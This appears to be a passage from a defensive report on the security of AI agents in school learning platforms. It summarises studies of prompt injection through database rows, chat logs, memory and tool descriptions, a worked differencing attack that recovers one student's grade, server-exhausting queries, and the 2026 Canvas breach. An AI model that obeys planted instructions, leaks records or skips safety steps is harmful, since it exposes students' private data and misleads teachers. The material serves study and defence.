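The criterion for success differs by technique. For the first six techniques, an attack succeeds if it has any unauthorised effect. For the next four, it succeeds if the agent's answer is within 10% of the false figure the attacker wanted. For the last four, it succeeds if the request uses more than five times the tokens or time of an ordinary one. Each technique was tested with only 25 attacks, so a 0% success rate is encouraging but doesn't rule out that the technique would occasionally succeed.

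Databricks blocked nearly all attempts at unauthorised access, and its agent often cited the policy it was following. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence for keeping firm rules in place throughout a session. But both commercial systems ran under their normal access controls, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from the agent's own refusals.

Both did badly when a planted document contradicted the database. For BigQuery, the researchers supplied the document as plain text, so its rates measure what happens once the agent reads a false document, but not how easily an attacker could get the agent to read one.

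Replacing the model did not solve the problem. The researchers ran one open-source system, DB-GPT, with four models. Planted claims of wider access worked 24% of the time with DeepSeek V3.2, 16% with GPT-5.2 and never with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But commands planted in data worked 44% of the time with Sonnet, 48% with GPT-5.2 and 24% with DeepSeek.

The test databases came from fields such as finance and e-commerce, so the percentages may not hold for schools. The results on planted text, forgotten rules and combined queries are the most relevant to student records. School databases also contain text from outsiders, and the attacker who logs in as an ordinary user closely resembles a student. The results on forged policies probably apply too, since universities often have several versions of their rules on late work or resits. An agent that trusts the wrong version could miscalculate marks without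 revealing private records. The results on planted program code matter only if the school's agent can run programs.

### Averages that give away a grade

Suppose an assistant may tell students the average mark for any group in their class, but never an individual's mark. A student asks for the average of all 25 students, which is 71.2, and then for the average without Ana, which is 71.5.

25 × 71.2 = 1,780

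24 × 71.5 = 1,716

1,780 − 1,716 = 64

Comparing the results of two queries can reveal that a student, Ana, scored 64. This is called a differencing attack. Both queries are permitted, so a system that checks each one separately will find nothing wrong.

A minimum group size is a common safeguard against this kind of disclosure. For example, the school might refuse to give an average for fewer than ten students. That would stop someone asking for the "average" of Ana alone, but it would allow both queries here, because the groups have 25 and 24 members. The disclosure is possible because the groups differ by only one person.

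The school could also refuse a query if its group is too similar to an earlier one, but the student could still work out Ana's mark. Suppose the class has two lab groups, one with 12 students, including Ana, and one with 13. The student asks for the average mark of each lab group, then the average for everyone except Ana. Any two of these three groups differ by at least 11 students. He can multiply each average by the size of its group to get the total, then add the two lab totals and subtract the total for everyone except Ana to get her mark. Two friends could also split the queries between them, so that neither account's history looks suspicious.

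Differencing can even happen by accident. If the average was 71.5 before Ana handed in her work late and 71.2 afterwards, anyone who saw both figures can work out her mark.

Rounding helps somewhat. If the software rounds both averages to one decimal place, Ana's mark could be any whole number from 62 to 66. If it rounds them to whole numbers, 71 and 72, her mark could be anywhere from 23 to 71, although further questions might narrow the range. The software could also limit the number of queries or add random noise to the answers. In a class of 25, one student's mark out of 100 can change the average by as much as four points, so enough noise to hide that change reliably would make the average noticeably less useful.

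An agent makes the attack easier because it can plan the queries and do the arithmetic. In one of Wang and colleagues' techniques, the attacker states only a general goal, and the agent finds a combination of permitted queries that achieves it. This worked in 20% to 40% of attempts on all four open-source systems. A model could get a perfect score on Fei and Yang's benchmark and still leak information this way, because the benchmark excludes such inferences.

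### Queries that exhaust the server

A university's academic integrity office might ask an agent to find pairs of students with suspiciously similar quiz answers. With 30,000 students, a simple comparison of every student with every other involves about 450 million pairs. The office is allowed to see the data and means no harm, but the query could slow the database for everyone, and an attacker could request a similar one to slow it on purpose.

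In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, an agent tried to combine every row of one table with every row of another, each with 13.8 million rows, and stopped responding for 30 minutes. The system, LAMBDA, could not cancel a query once it had started. Successful attacks of this type on LAMBDA took an average of 46 times as long as an ordinary request.

Many small steps can have the same effect. A user might tell the agent to keep refining its search until it has found every suspicious record, which gives it no clear stopping point. A user might also ask it to calculate a figure in both SQL and the programming language Python, then explain any difference. Some databases drop the remainder when they divide whole numbers, so 37 divided by 1,000 can be 0 in SQL but 0.037 in Python. An agent that does not recognise the cause may keep recalculating.

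Most of the successful attacks in the table would not have brought down a server, since a request that costs five times the usual amount may only increase the bill. Timing and shared hardware matter more. If the agent shares a database server with course registration, a few very slow queries on the morning registration opens could keep students out of classes they need.

### What database permissions stop

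Database permissions apply to any query the model writes, but the broader the account's access, the less they protect. The table compares a service account that can read everything with a login that has only the user's rights.

| Failure | Service account that can read everything | Login limited to the asker's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised query | The database runs it | The database refuses it |
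| Instructions stored in a row | They can expose any record in the database | They can expose only what the asker may see |
| Secrets from permitted queries | Possible | Still possible if the asker may request averages |
| Exhausted server | Possible | Still possible |

Permissions control which data a query may use, but not how much work it causes, so preventing overload requires other controls, such as time limits and spending caps. Data access also has to be restricted for each person. A login for the role of "student" would let every student read every other student's marks unless row-level security or a fixed query restricted each of them to their own.

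Database permissions only partly limit the harm from instructions hidden in rows, because they depend on who asked the question, not on who wrote the text the agent reads. Suppose a student hides an instruction in an extension request, and the agent reads it while working for his teacher under her login. The database will stop the agent from opening another teacher's courses, but will let it read the marks of everyone in her own courses. If the agent can also reply to the request, it may send the student his classmates' marks without anyone exceeding their permissions.

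## What the agent stores and reads again later

A hidden instruction in an extension request stays in the database until an agent reads it. Agents and the software around them also store text of their own, such as notes on past chats and records of what a student finds hard. When a later session loads that text into the context, it also loads any attack the text contains.

### Four stores

Conversation memory holds facts and summaries from earlier chats. A learner profile records what a student has mastered and where she struggles. Searchable course material supplies passages that the agent retrieves. Logs record messages, ratings and quiz answers for later analysis or for retraining the model. The table shows typical arrangements, though products differ.

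| Store | Who can write to it | Who reads it later | How long an entry lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation memory | The student, by chatting; indirectly, anyone who wrote a file or web page the agent read | The agent, in the same student's later chats; if students share one memory, in everyone's | Until the agent overwrites it or someone deletes it |
| Learner profile | The tutor's software, judging from the student's answers | The tutor, when it chooses the next exercise; often the teacher | Usually at least a course, with constant updates |
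| Searchable course material | Teachers and publishers; students too, if it includes forum posts or shared notes | The agent, for every student whose question matches | Until staff remove the document and update the search index |
| Logs | Students, with every message, rating and answer | Teachers' analysis agents, developers and training software | As long as the school or vendor keeps them, which for IgniteAI Agent's chats is about two years |

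*ExpertAgent* (Zhu, Liu and Jiang, 2025) describes a prototype tutor with at least three of these stores. The tutor updates its profile of the student after each interaction, noting correct reasoning and misconceptions, and uses the profile to choose exercises and set their difficulty. It retrieves course passages from a database that searches by meaning. It also saves students' feedback and learning histories in files for analysis and "continuous improvement". Zhu and colleagues asked volunteers how useful and easy to use the tutor was, but did not test its security.

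An attacker can do more with a profile that stores free text than with one that stores only fixed labels. ExpertAgent's course map marks each topic as untouched, learning, mastered or weak. Those labels can be wrong, but they cannot carry an instruction the way a free-text note about a misconception could.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways in which agents write to memory. An agent may obey an explicit request to remember something, follow a standing order to save whatever seems relevant, summarise a long session, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Only the first requires an attacker to supply text that looks like a command. For example, a false claim that appears in several documents is more likely to be kept in a summary because repetition makes it look important. On two general-purpose agents, the attacks succeeded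 about half the time on average. Agents that wrote and read memory more freely were easier to exploit, which is a problem for AI tutors because they rely on such memory use to personalise their teaching.

Stored information can also become inaccurate without an attacker. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes how ordinary conversations can gradually distort what an agent stores about its user. A tutor that has wrongly recorded a student as weak at algebra might keep giving her easy questions, and her correct answers to them would do little to change the record.

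### From one session to another

A one-off injection affects only the session in which the agent reads the hostile text. A discussion post might distort the summary a teacher asks for, but the attack ends when she closes the session, unless the agent reads the post again. A stored injection can take effect in another session, where it can affect a different user and act with that user's permissions.

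In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare hostile instructions that remain in an agent's files or memory to stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker leaves code on a web page and it runs in the browser of anyone who later opens the page. They built 486 test cases about shopping, travel and finance and ran them on five models. In each case, they gave the agent a hostile request, ended the session, and erased the conversation but kept the agent's files and memory. They then made an honest request in a new session.

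The attacks achieved their aim 41.9% of the time. On average, agents saved the hostile text in 77% of attempts, loaded 86% of what they had saved, and acted on 65% of what they had loaded. False facts worked 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attempts to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for attempts to change its preferences. A false exam date may therefore be a more realistic threat than an instruction to favour one student.

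The agent always reread text in files that it loads at the start of every session, but it reread text that it had to search for about half the time. Learner profiles probably resemble the files loaded every session, and course material probably resembles the text found by search. However, a planted course document can affect the whole class, whereas a planted profile entry normally affects one student.

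Filters did badly against these attacks because false facts contain little that such a filter can recognise. PIGuard, which caught most of the attacks on AI graders, caught 14.8% of these when they first reached the agent and 36.2% when the agent read them again later.

The victim may not notice the attack. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an agent saves an instruction from an imported note as a default rule. In a later session, it writes the expense summary its user asked for but names the wrong recipient. Similarly, a teacher who asks for a list of deadline extensions could get a complete, tidy list with one wrong date.

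### A chat message that reaches the instructor

Suppose a student, Ben, is falling behind and does not want his instructor to know. He asks the course tutor about an assignment and adds an instruction telling any software that later analyses the chats to leave him out of lists of struggling students. The tutor answers his question and ignores the instruction, but the software logs the whole message.

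On Friday the instructor asks a second agent which students need help. Software loads the week's messages into that agent's context, including Ben's. If the model follows the instruction in Ben's message, it leaves him off the list it gives the instructor. Ben does not need to be logged in, and he has never had access to the second agent.

If the second agent can also look up grades and send messages, Ben could use his sentence to request his classmates' marks. As with the extension request, the agent would act with the instructor's permissions, so checking Ben's would not prevent this.

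Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides (2026), in *ITAS*, describe a real tutoring system with the same path from log to instructor, used in a graduate quantum computing course. Its instructor agent reads pseudonymised logs and has no tools for running queries, so the main danger is a false answer. The software cuts each message to 300 characters, which would exclude the long fabricated examples that fooled AI graders but leaves room for an instruction. It also groups each student's messages together, so a student could spread a longer text over several messages. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides say they did not test injection through students' writing.

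Replacing Ben's name with a pseudonym does not hide his sentence. According to *From Prototype to Classroom* (2026), a companion paper, the system never shows the instructor individual transcripts, so that students feel free to admit confusion. This is a good reason to withhold them, but the instructor would then not see the message that distorted the answer.

### How well planted memories work

*From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) reports the highest success rates. The researchers took 36 tools from each of two agent toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and paired each tool with a copy labelled as risky. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A message asked the agent to remember always to use the risky copy. The researchers then reset the session but kept the memory, and gave the agent an ordinary task.

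The agents called the risky tool first in 97.2% to 100% of tasks. In another test, a stored preference for a faster workflow made them skip or reorder safety steps in 52.8% to 69.4% of tasks. They did neither when their memory was empty or held a harmless preference.

These figures partly measure obedience, because in the published examples the user asked the agent to store the preference, and the agent's own instructions told it to follow the user's stored preferences. A student who did this to his own tutor would mostly affect himself. The results matter more if a student's text can reach the memory of a teacher's agent, but the study provides little evidence of how often that would happen. The finding that applies more widely is that the agents still went back to the risky tools in every test when the user later asked for the safe ones. A teacher who corrects an agent in the chat may therefore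 also need to delete the stored entry.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu et al., 2025) shows that an attacker can plant a memory in an agent just by asking questions. The agents in the study stored past questions with the reasoning that answered them, then used the most similar entries as examples for new questions. The attacker adds a hint to a question that leads the agent into a false step, then shortens the hint over repeated questions until the stored question looks ordinary but the reasoning stored with it still contains the false step. When another user asks something similar, the agent copies the false step.

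On agents running GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 98.2% of the attack questions planted a bad entry in memory, and 76.8% of the victims' later questions produced the wrong result the attacker wanted. The agent closest to a tutor answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and the attack worked on it 68.9% of the time. But its memory held only ten attack questions among 30 honest ones. When the researchers gave a medical agent 100 honest questions instead of 25, the success rate fell from 69% to 31%, though it barely fell in two other settings.

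The attack also requires all users to share one memory. A tutor that reuses good explanations from other students' chats would meet this condition. The attack would not work on a tutor with a separate memory for each student, unless the attacker could log in as the victim.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the case of a teacher's agent reading a student's post. It placed hostile text in one tool result and followed the agent through later office tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems, the text affected 8% to 21% of later tasks, or 9% to 46% after another model had tailored it to the memory system. In longer and more varied runs, with about 50 earlier conversations already in memory, it affected at most 5.3% of tasks, but with one memory system, 45% of runs still had at least one affected task. A teacher's agent that had been in use for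 a term would probably be harder to influence than a new one, but it would still be vulnerable.

### Planted course material

ExpertAgent draws its teaching content from validated course documents to make its answers more reliable, which makes sense while staff control the collection. If students can add shared notes or forum answers, a student could plant a plausible error about a formula or a deadline, and the tutor might repeat it to classmates and cite the page as its source. The commercial database agents that Wang and colleagues tested usually followed a planted document over the database when the two conflicted.

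A school can prevent most of this by letting only staff add documents, but it would lose the explanations that students write for each other, which are sometimes clearer than the textbook. It could instead keep student explanations in a separate collection and have the tutor label them as students' work.

### Retraining on failures

AgentTune is a software library for building and training agents. It includes a loop that detects an agent's failures, turns them into training examples, retrains the model and tests the new version before releasing it. Its developers, Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, warn in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (October 2026) that anyone who can influence what the agent receives in use can also influence the training data. Operators should therefore treat that data as open to attackers and vet it before retraining.

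The test before release can approve a model that improved on poisoned test cases, because it measures accuracy and does not check where the data came from. The test cases come from the agent's own past successes, and one demonstration, on bank identity checks, had only six.

Lyngkhoi and colleagues did not test such an attack, but one could happen in a school. An AI tutor might give hints, and students who wanted the full solution might rate them as unhelpful. If the system counts low ratings as failures, it will train the next version to reveal more of the solution. If it also builds its test cases from highly rated chats, the new version will pass those tests. The students would not need to write hostile text or coordinate.

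AgentTune's records also keep personal details unless the operator removes them. In its banking example, names, dates of birth and incomes pass into the retraining data. Grades and accommodations in a school's logs could end up in a model the same way.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it limits | What personalisation it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stores for each user and course | Spread from one student to another | The tutor cannot reuse what helped other students or what it learned about this one elsewhere |
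| Recorded provenance (who wrote each entry, and where) | Untrusted text that passes for the school's own | The tutor loses useful notes if software discards those it cannot trace |
| Expiry | How long a planted entry works | The tutor forgets long-standing difficulties |
| Review before reuse | Entries that a person or filter recognises as bad | The tutor adapts more slowly |
| Deletion after an incident | Further harm from entries that staff can find | The student loses real progress if staff restore an older copy |

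Giving each student a separate store is probably the best place to start, because most of what a tutor needs to know about a student comes from that student's own work. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests with invented users in which dividing the store, filtering entries by owner or checking the owner before use could each stop one user's entries from reaching another. None of these measures helps with the instructor's agent in Ben's case, because that agent has to read every student's messages.

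Recording where each memory came from would help there, but only if ordinary software, rather than the model, acts on that record. Xu and colleagues kept the developer's rules and the user's preferences in separate memories and told the model that the rules came first. In LangChain, this cut the attack's success rate to 8.3% on GPT-5 mini and 2.8% on Claude. In LlamaIndex, the rate was still 58.3% on Claude and 100% on Gemini. Dash and colleagues add that current agents have no robust way to track where a memory came from, and tracking is harder when a memory summarizes several sources.

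A stricter rule would let the agent save only what its user explicitly asks it to remember. If software enforced this rule, outside documents could not plant false memories, as they did in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in *Hidden in Memory* (2026). The rule would also prevent a profile like ExpertAgent's, which depends on the tutor drawing its own conclusions from the student's work.

Expiry works better for some systems than others. In Yang and colleagues' longer runs, the hostile text's effect faded in four memory systems, but in Letta, which keeps a core memory in every session, the text continued to affect about 15% of tasks. An attacker can also get around expiry by planting an entry shortly before the victim's session. The end of a course is a natural expiry date for most notes, although a student with a lasting difficulty would have to explain it again each term.

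No teacher could review a profile that changes after every interaction, so software would have to do most of the review. *MemPoison* (2026) found that existing checks that run when the agent saves a memory become much less effective against anything subtler than direct corruption. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any risky question. It caught 29 of 90 attacks on the multiple-choice agent, and on one set of medical records it flagged 34 of 50 legitimate questions. Human review makes more sense for course documents and retraining data, which change less often and affect more people.

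To remove a planted entry, staff have to delete its copies as well as the original. An agent that acts on the entry may save a record of what it did, and that record can also contain the planted instruction. In Yang and colleagues' tests with tailored text, such copies were present in 37% to 63% of the later sessions in which the hostile text came back. If the model has already been retrained on the text, deleting it from the logs does not change the model, so the school would have to return to an earlier version or train a new one on cleaned data.

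## Access tokens, connectors and the platform underneath

Someone has to give an agent access to the platform before it can read a learner profile or a gradebook. IgniteAI Agent is part of Canvas and works within the permissions of the teacher who opens it. An agent from another company, such as Claude on a teacher's laptop, needs an access token. This is a long string of characters that the software around the model attaches to each request in place of a username and password.

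### Tokens and scopes

Canvas issues tokens in two ways. A teacher can create a personal token in her account settings and paste it into another program. Or the program can send her to a Canvas page where she logs in and approves its request, and Canvas then gives the program a token. The second method uses the OAuth standard. Tokens issued this way expire after an hour, but the program can renew them without asking her again. Instructure's developer guide *OAuth2* compares storing a token to storing the user's password.

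A program that uses OAuth also needs a developer key, which identifies it to Canvas. The school's Canvas administrator can restrict the key to a list of scopes, each of which permits one kind of request. Instructure's *Developer Keys* gives this scope for reading a course's rubrics:

`url:GET|/api/v1/courses/:course_id/rubrics`

If a key has a list of scopes, Canvas rejects any request outside that list, regardless of what the model has read. A key without scopes lets the program reach everything its user can reach, as a personal token ordinarily does. In December 2025, the *Security Policy* of Canvas MCP, an open-source connector, warned users that personal tokens give full access to their accounts.

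Even a scoped token usually covers every course its user can open, because `:course_id` in the example above stands for any course. Suppose a teacher can open four current courses and 16 from past years, each with 30 different students. When she asks her agent about one course, the token gives it access to the records of all 600 students. A malicious instruction posted in that course's discussion could therefore lead the agent to records in the other 19.

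Administrators can also widen this access by accident. If they remove the restriction from a scoped Canvas key, its existing tokens keep working and can immediately reach everything their users can. An administrator who does this to fix one broken feature could give a program much wider access through every teacher who uses it, without any of them having to approve it. In the opposite case, when administrators add scopes to an unrestricted key, Canvas cancels the existing tokens.

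Instructure's *Canvas Deploy Notes (2025-10-08)* (2025) capped students' personal access tokens at 120 days but set no limit for teachers. After the breach in spring 2026, Instructure cancelled existing personal tokens and set a maximum of 90 days, according to Ohio State University's *CarmenCanvas* (2026). Universities add their own rules. The University of Florida does not allow students to have tokens, according to its *API Tokens* page, while BYU-Idaho's *Canvas API Token Request Process* offers them read-only tokens.

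A shorter lifetime limits how long a stolen token works, but not how much data it can reach. A token that lasts 90 days is valid for most of a semester, and the attackers in the 2026 breach needed only about three days to copy the data they took.

### Two connectors for Canvas

A connector turns the platform's functions into tools that a model can call. If a teacher asks who has not submitted Assignment 3, the model calls a tool such as `list_submissions`. The connector translates the call into a request to the Canvas API, attaches the token and returns the result as text.

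Canvas MCP is a free connector created by Vishal Sachdev, who also makes a course-search tool for the University of Illinois. Its latest version, 1.16.1, came out in November 2026. Atomic Jolt, an education software company, sells a search tool for Canvas and gives its customers a connector at no extra cost. It announced the connector in June 2025 in *Bring AI to Canvas LMS*, which gives no version number, so the product may have changed since.

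| | Atomic Jolt's service | Canvas MCP 1.16.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | On Atomic Jolt's servers | On the user's computer, or on a server that the school runs behind its own login |
| How it logs in | OAuth, with a developer key that the school sets up | The user's own Canvas token |
| Tools | Nearly every function of the Canvas API | Up to 128, with fewer switched on by default |
| Anonymisation | None mentioned | Optional |
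| Code execution | None mentioned | Optional, in a restricted environment |
| Record of the agent's actions | "Complete audit trail" | Optional log |
| Stated limitations | None | The restricted environment can leak; privacy depends on the settings and the AI provider |

Atomic Jolt's login method is better in principle because the school can restrict the key. But the company also advertises complete access to Canvas, and a school that wants complete access has little reason to choose a short list of scopes. One Canvas token can also hold only about 110 scopes on average, so a program that uses nearly every function needs either several tokens or an unscoped key, and the unscoped key is less work.

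Another weakness in the announcement's sample configuration is that it puts a token from Atomic Jolt in the service's web address, which begins with "http" rather than the encrypted "https". Instructure tells developers to keep Canvas tokens out of web addresses because they can end up in logs. Atomic Jolt promises encrypted connections elsewhere in the post, so the "http" may be a mistake, but a school should ask the company before copying the address.

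Canvas MCP's installer asks the user to paste in a personal token, which may conflict with Instructure's rules. Instructure's OAuth guide forbids applications from asking other people for such tokens and requires OAuth for any application with several users. It is unclear whether these rules cover a program that each teacher runs on her own computer. They seem to apply more clearly to a shared server for a whole university, which Canvas MCP also supports.

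Canvas MCP's anonymisation replaces students' names with codes before the text reaches the AI company, and it masks email addresses and some other identifying patterns in posts and submissions. It cannot hide the identity of a student who describes her own surgery in an essay, and it does not stop prompt injection. In the December 2025 policy, the developers called the setting necessary for FERPA compliance. They now claim only that it can help a school meet its obligations, which is more accurate.

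For jobs with 30 or more items, the agent can write a short TypeScript program and run it on the user's computer. The model then doesn't have to read every item, but a single step can change hundreds of grades. In December 2025, such a program could use the teacher's token and contact any website, with almost no restrictions. The current version prevents these programs from writing files or launching other programs and ends them after two minutes. The limits on network access are only "best-effort", and the developers warn that the setup is "not a complete security boundary". A program that has loaded student records could leak them through a single successful connection. The project also closed its public server because, without a login, it would have exposed this tool to strangers.

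The project's release notes show how hard it is to protect a connector from hostile text. Version 1.9.0 began marking everything from Canvas as data rather than instructions and added a preview before the agent could message several people. The developers later published a security advisory on prompt injection. Version 1.13.0 made shared servers read-only unless their operator names the tools that may make changes, and version 1.16.0 fixed the last issue from that advisory.

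Canvas MCP's developers publish its flaws, whereas Atomic Jolt's announcement is marketing, so the long list of repairs does not make Canvas MCP the riskier product. Instructure will not tell schools which is safer, because it does not thoroughly review the code of outside integrations or audit their security. Instructure's *Administrative guidelines for managing Inherited Developer Keys* leaves that vetting to each school's administrators.

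### Tool descriptions as a supply-chain risk

Each tool has a description of what it does and when to use it. When an agent's software connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of tools and adds their descriptions to the model's context. A malicious description can therefore influence the model before anyone uses the tool, which Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) calls "line jumping". *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) reports that the applications that run agents store these descriptions without validating them.

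A connector's description can also affect how the agent uses other connectors. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with an agent connected to WhatsApp. The researchers added a second connector that offered a harmless fact of the day. After the user had approved it, the connector replaced its description with instructions for the agent to send the user's WhatsApp history to the attacker's number. The second connector had no access to WhatsApp, so the attack depended on the agent using the WhatsApp connector.

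The demonstration used a messaging app, but a teacher could create the same conditions by installing a free quiz-making connector alongside Canvas MCP. The quiz maker would have no Canvas token. Its description could still contain an instruction to include students' scores in the text the agent sends to the quiz maker, and the agent would fetch those scores with the teacher's token.

Two connectors can also offer tools with the same name, and the software may then call the wrong one. A fake `list_submissions` tool would not receive the Canvas token, but it could return an invented list of submissions or text containing hidden instructions.

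Security engineers call this a supply-chain risk because the attack arrives through a component the victim chose to install. Reviewing the connector before installation is not enough, because the supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, can change the descriptions later. If the connector runs on the teacher's own computer, the school can stay on a version it has checked and compare the old and new descriptions before each update. A hosted service can change its descriptions at any time without the school installing anything.

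### The Canvas breach of 2026

In April and May 2026, criminals broke into Canvas. The breach is relevant to AI agents because they depend on the same platform, logins and APIs, although the criminals did not attack an agent or need a model to follow a hidden instruction.

The fullest public account of the method comes from a webinar that Instructure held for customers, which the education technology analyst Phil Hill summarised in *A Technical Deep Dive Is Not a Crisis Response*. According to his summary, the attackers used Free-for-Teacher, a version of Canvas that individual teachers could use without their schools. On 22 April they submitted a support ticket linking to a file that contained hidden code. A customer service representative opened the ticket on 25 April, and the code ran in the representative's logged-in browser. The attackers then used the representative's access to copy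 data through Canvas's APIs between 28 and 30 April. Instructure noticed on 29 April and had shut them out by the next day.

On 6 May, Instructure told customers that Canvas was fully operational and that there was no ongoing unauthorised activity. The attackers returned on 7 May through a similar flaw in the discussion feature. They posted a ransom note using a tool for customising Canvas pages, and the note appeared on the login screens of about 300 institutions. Instructure's *Incident Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that this second attack lasted about ten minutes and that the attackers took no further data. The company still took Canvas offline during final exams, and the service was not fully back until 9 May. Hill reported in *Instructure Is Risking the Trust That Built Canvas* that the University of Texas at San Antonio postponed exams.

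Instructure confirmed that the stolen data included usernames, email addresses, course names, enrolment information and messages. It found no sign that the attackers had taken coursework or passwords. ShinyHunters, the group behind the attack, claimed to have billions of messages and data on more than 275 million people, according to 404 Media's *'The Biggest Student Data Privacy Disaster in History'*. Neither Instructure's fact sheet nor its *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026) gives a total. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Between a Breach and a Hard Place* (2026) puts the number of affected institutions at 8,809, a figure the attackers also claimed.

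On 11 May, Instructure announced an agreement under which the attackers returned the data and supplied logs as evidence that they had destroyed their copies. The company acknowledges that there is "never complete certainty" with cybercriminals.

The first stage closely resembles the Supabase demonstration, in which an outsider's support ticket also reached a reader with much wider access. In that case a model followed a written instruction, while in Canvas a browser ran code. A browser can block code that the website has not approved, but there is no equally reliable way to stop a model from following written instructions. Helme argues in *The Instructure Canvas Breach 2026* that a policy of blocking unapproved code could have stopped the Canvas attack at the support ticket. Helme's company sells a service that monitors these policies.

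The attackers in the breach did not need anyone's password, because the representative's session already gave them access to the APIs. A teacher's token on a laptop works the same way. It gives access to much less, but a university may have hundreds of them. Instructure's response included cancelling tokens and replacing keys. According to Instructure's list of changes (2026), some institutions had used their own code to accept permission requests on users' behalf when an outside tool opened, and the company now requires users to approve these requests themselves.

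Schools could have done little to prevent the theft, because they all relied on one platform that also served free accounts. Even a school that had perfectly restricted its own agents would have had its messages stolen. Helme infers that the representative's session could reach every institution's data. This is the most plausible explanation for the scale of the theft, although Instructure has not described how those sessions work.

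Messages were probably the most sensitive data the attackers took. Ian Linkletter, a librarian who supported Canvas at the University of British Columbia, told 404 Media that students use them to explain bereavements, illnesses and disability accommodations, and to report sexual assault. Free text also takes a long time to assess. Portland State University's *Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported in late July that the attackers had accessed its users' messages, but Instructure did not expect to finish analysing their contents until late September.

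Agents could add to the problem by writing more messages. Instructure says the stolen fields were not meant to contain grades, but if an agent messages every student who scored below 70%, the inbox then contains information about grades.

### What schools were told to do

Federal Student Aid's *Technology Security Alert* (2026), from an office of the US Department of Education, passed on Instructure's advice to replace the credentials for local integrations, outside learning tools, single sign-on and APIs. It also told institutions to search their logs for unusual access, especially between 25 April and 8 May, and to confirm that no vendor had unnecessary access to student data. Instructure had publicly told customers that they did not need to do anything, which did not fit well with the alert.

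The advice was also too general. Many outside tools connect to an LMS through a standard called Learning Tools Interoperability (LTI). In version 1.1, the LMS and the tool share a secret, so replacing it after a breach makes sense. In version 1.3, each side keeps its own private key, and Hill points out that these keys generally don't need to be replaced. Tool companies spent weeks explaining this to worried customers.

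EDUCAUSE Review's *How Higher Education Is Responding to the Canvas LMS Incident* (2026) found that some schools cut the links between Canvas and their student records during finals, while others kept them and watched more closely. Turning off idle developer keys is a simpler precaution that also works before a breach. MOREnet's *Instructure/Canvas Security Incident* explains how administrators can do this and see when each key was last used. A good candidate would be the key for a connector that a teacher tried once and forgot.

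### Browser agents that students run themselves

Limits on access tokens do not affect an agent that works through a student's browser. A student can log in to Canvas, or give the agent her password, and tell it to finish the assignments due that day. The agent then reads the page, clicks and types much as she would. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, Mills describes testing Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, in a free Canvas account in 2025. Comet started the quizzes right away.

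When a program uses a token, the platform can at least identify the token and cancel it. A browser agent uses the student's ordinary session and sends the same clicks and form entries she would. Blackboard's *The Latest Front in the Battle for Academic Integrity*, also from 2025, concludes that no LMS vendor can reliably detect such an agent, "much less block one". A platform could look for unnaturally smooth mouse movements or very fast answers, but an agent can slow down. Some disabled students use software that controls the mouse or keyboard for them, and a platform that mistook it for an agent could lock them out of an exam.

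Blackboard therefore leaves the short-term response mostly to institutions. They can set rules on AI agents or use a lockdown browser, which restricts what else a student can do during a test. Schools that own their pupils' devices can block agents more thoroughly than universities can. In the longer term, the company wants teachers to redesign assessments so that students have more reason to do the work.

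Mills, who teaches writing online, doubts that better assignments will be enough, because a student who hands everything to an agent may never find out what the assignment was. Moving the work into the classroom would exclude some students with jobs, children or disabilities. She wants AI companies to make their agents refuse coursework inside an LMS, or at least label the agents so the platform can block them. Mills is right that an imperfect barrier can still be worth having. A determined student could switch to an unlabelled agent, but labels from the few largest companies would probably stop a lot of casual use.

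Instructure rejected a customer's request to block agents from logging in for students, marking it "Will not consider". Yet its *Canvas Deploy Notes (2025-11-05)* (2025) justify the limit on students' tokens as a way to make it harder for them to bypass assignments or cheat, although a student with a browser agent can do both without a token.

The student also takes a risk, because her agent reads classmates' posts while logged in as her and may be able to open her email in another tab. A hidden instruction in a post could lead it to send a private message to someone else or submit the wrong file. This is an inference from tests of other agents, since none of these sources describes such an attack in an LMS. If it happened, the platform's log would record it only as the student's action.

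## Limits on what the agent may do

A school has little control over a browser agent that a student runs on her own laptop, but it can decide what its own agents can do. The guiding principle, which security engineers call least privilege, is that a program should have only the rights its task requires. The table lists eight ways to apply this principle to an agent. They are ranked only roughly from strongest to weakest because they protect different things. For example, row-level security limits which records a query returns, while a sandbox restricts what programs written by the agent can do.

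| Limit | What enforces it | What it stops | What it leaves open | Work it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | The software around the model, which has no code for the action | The action, whatever text the model reads | False answers; the same effect through another tool | Almost none, but staff do the job by hand |
| Fixed queries with typed parameters | Code that runs a prewritten query and checks each value | Any query the developer did not write | Queries about the wrong person, if the model chooses the value | One query for each kind of question |
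| Read-only views | The database, through the rights of the agent's account | Changes, and access to data outside the view | Everything in the view, about everyone in it | A view for each job, with upkeep |
| Row-level security under the user's own identity | The database, on every query | Access to rows the user may not see | Misuse of rows the user may see | A rule for each table, and a reliable way to establish who is asking |
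| Narrow tokens | The platform, which rejects requests outside the token's scopes | Kinds of request the agent does not need | Misuse of permitted requests | Choosing scopes and cancelling old tokens |
| Sandboxed code without network access | The operating system | Programs that open other files or send data out | Damage inside the sandbox; output that goes back to the model | Setup, and exceptions for legitimate programs |
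| Staged file changes | The file system, which keeps the originals | Permanent loss of overwritten or deleted files | Leaks; bad changes that a reviewer accepts | Special software, and time to review |
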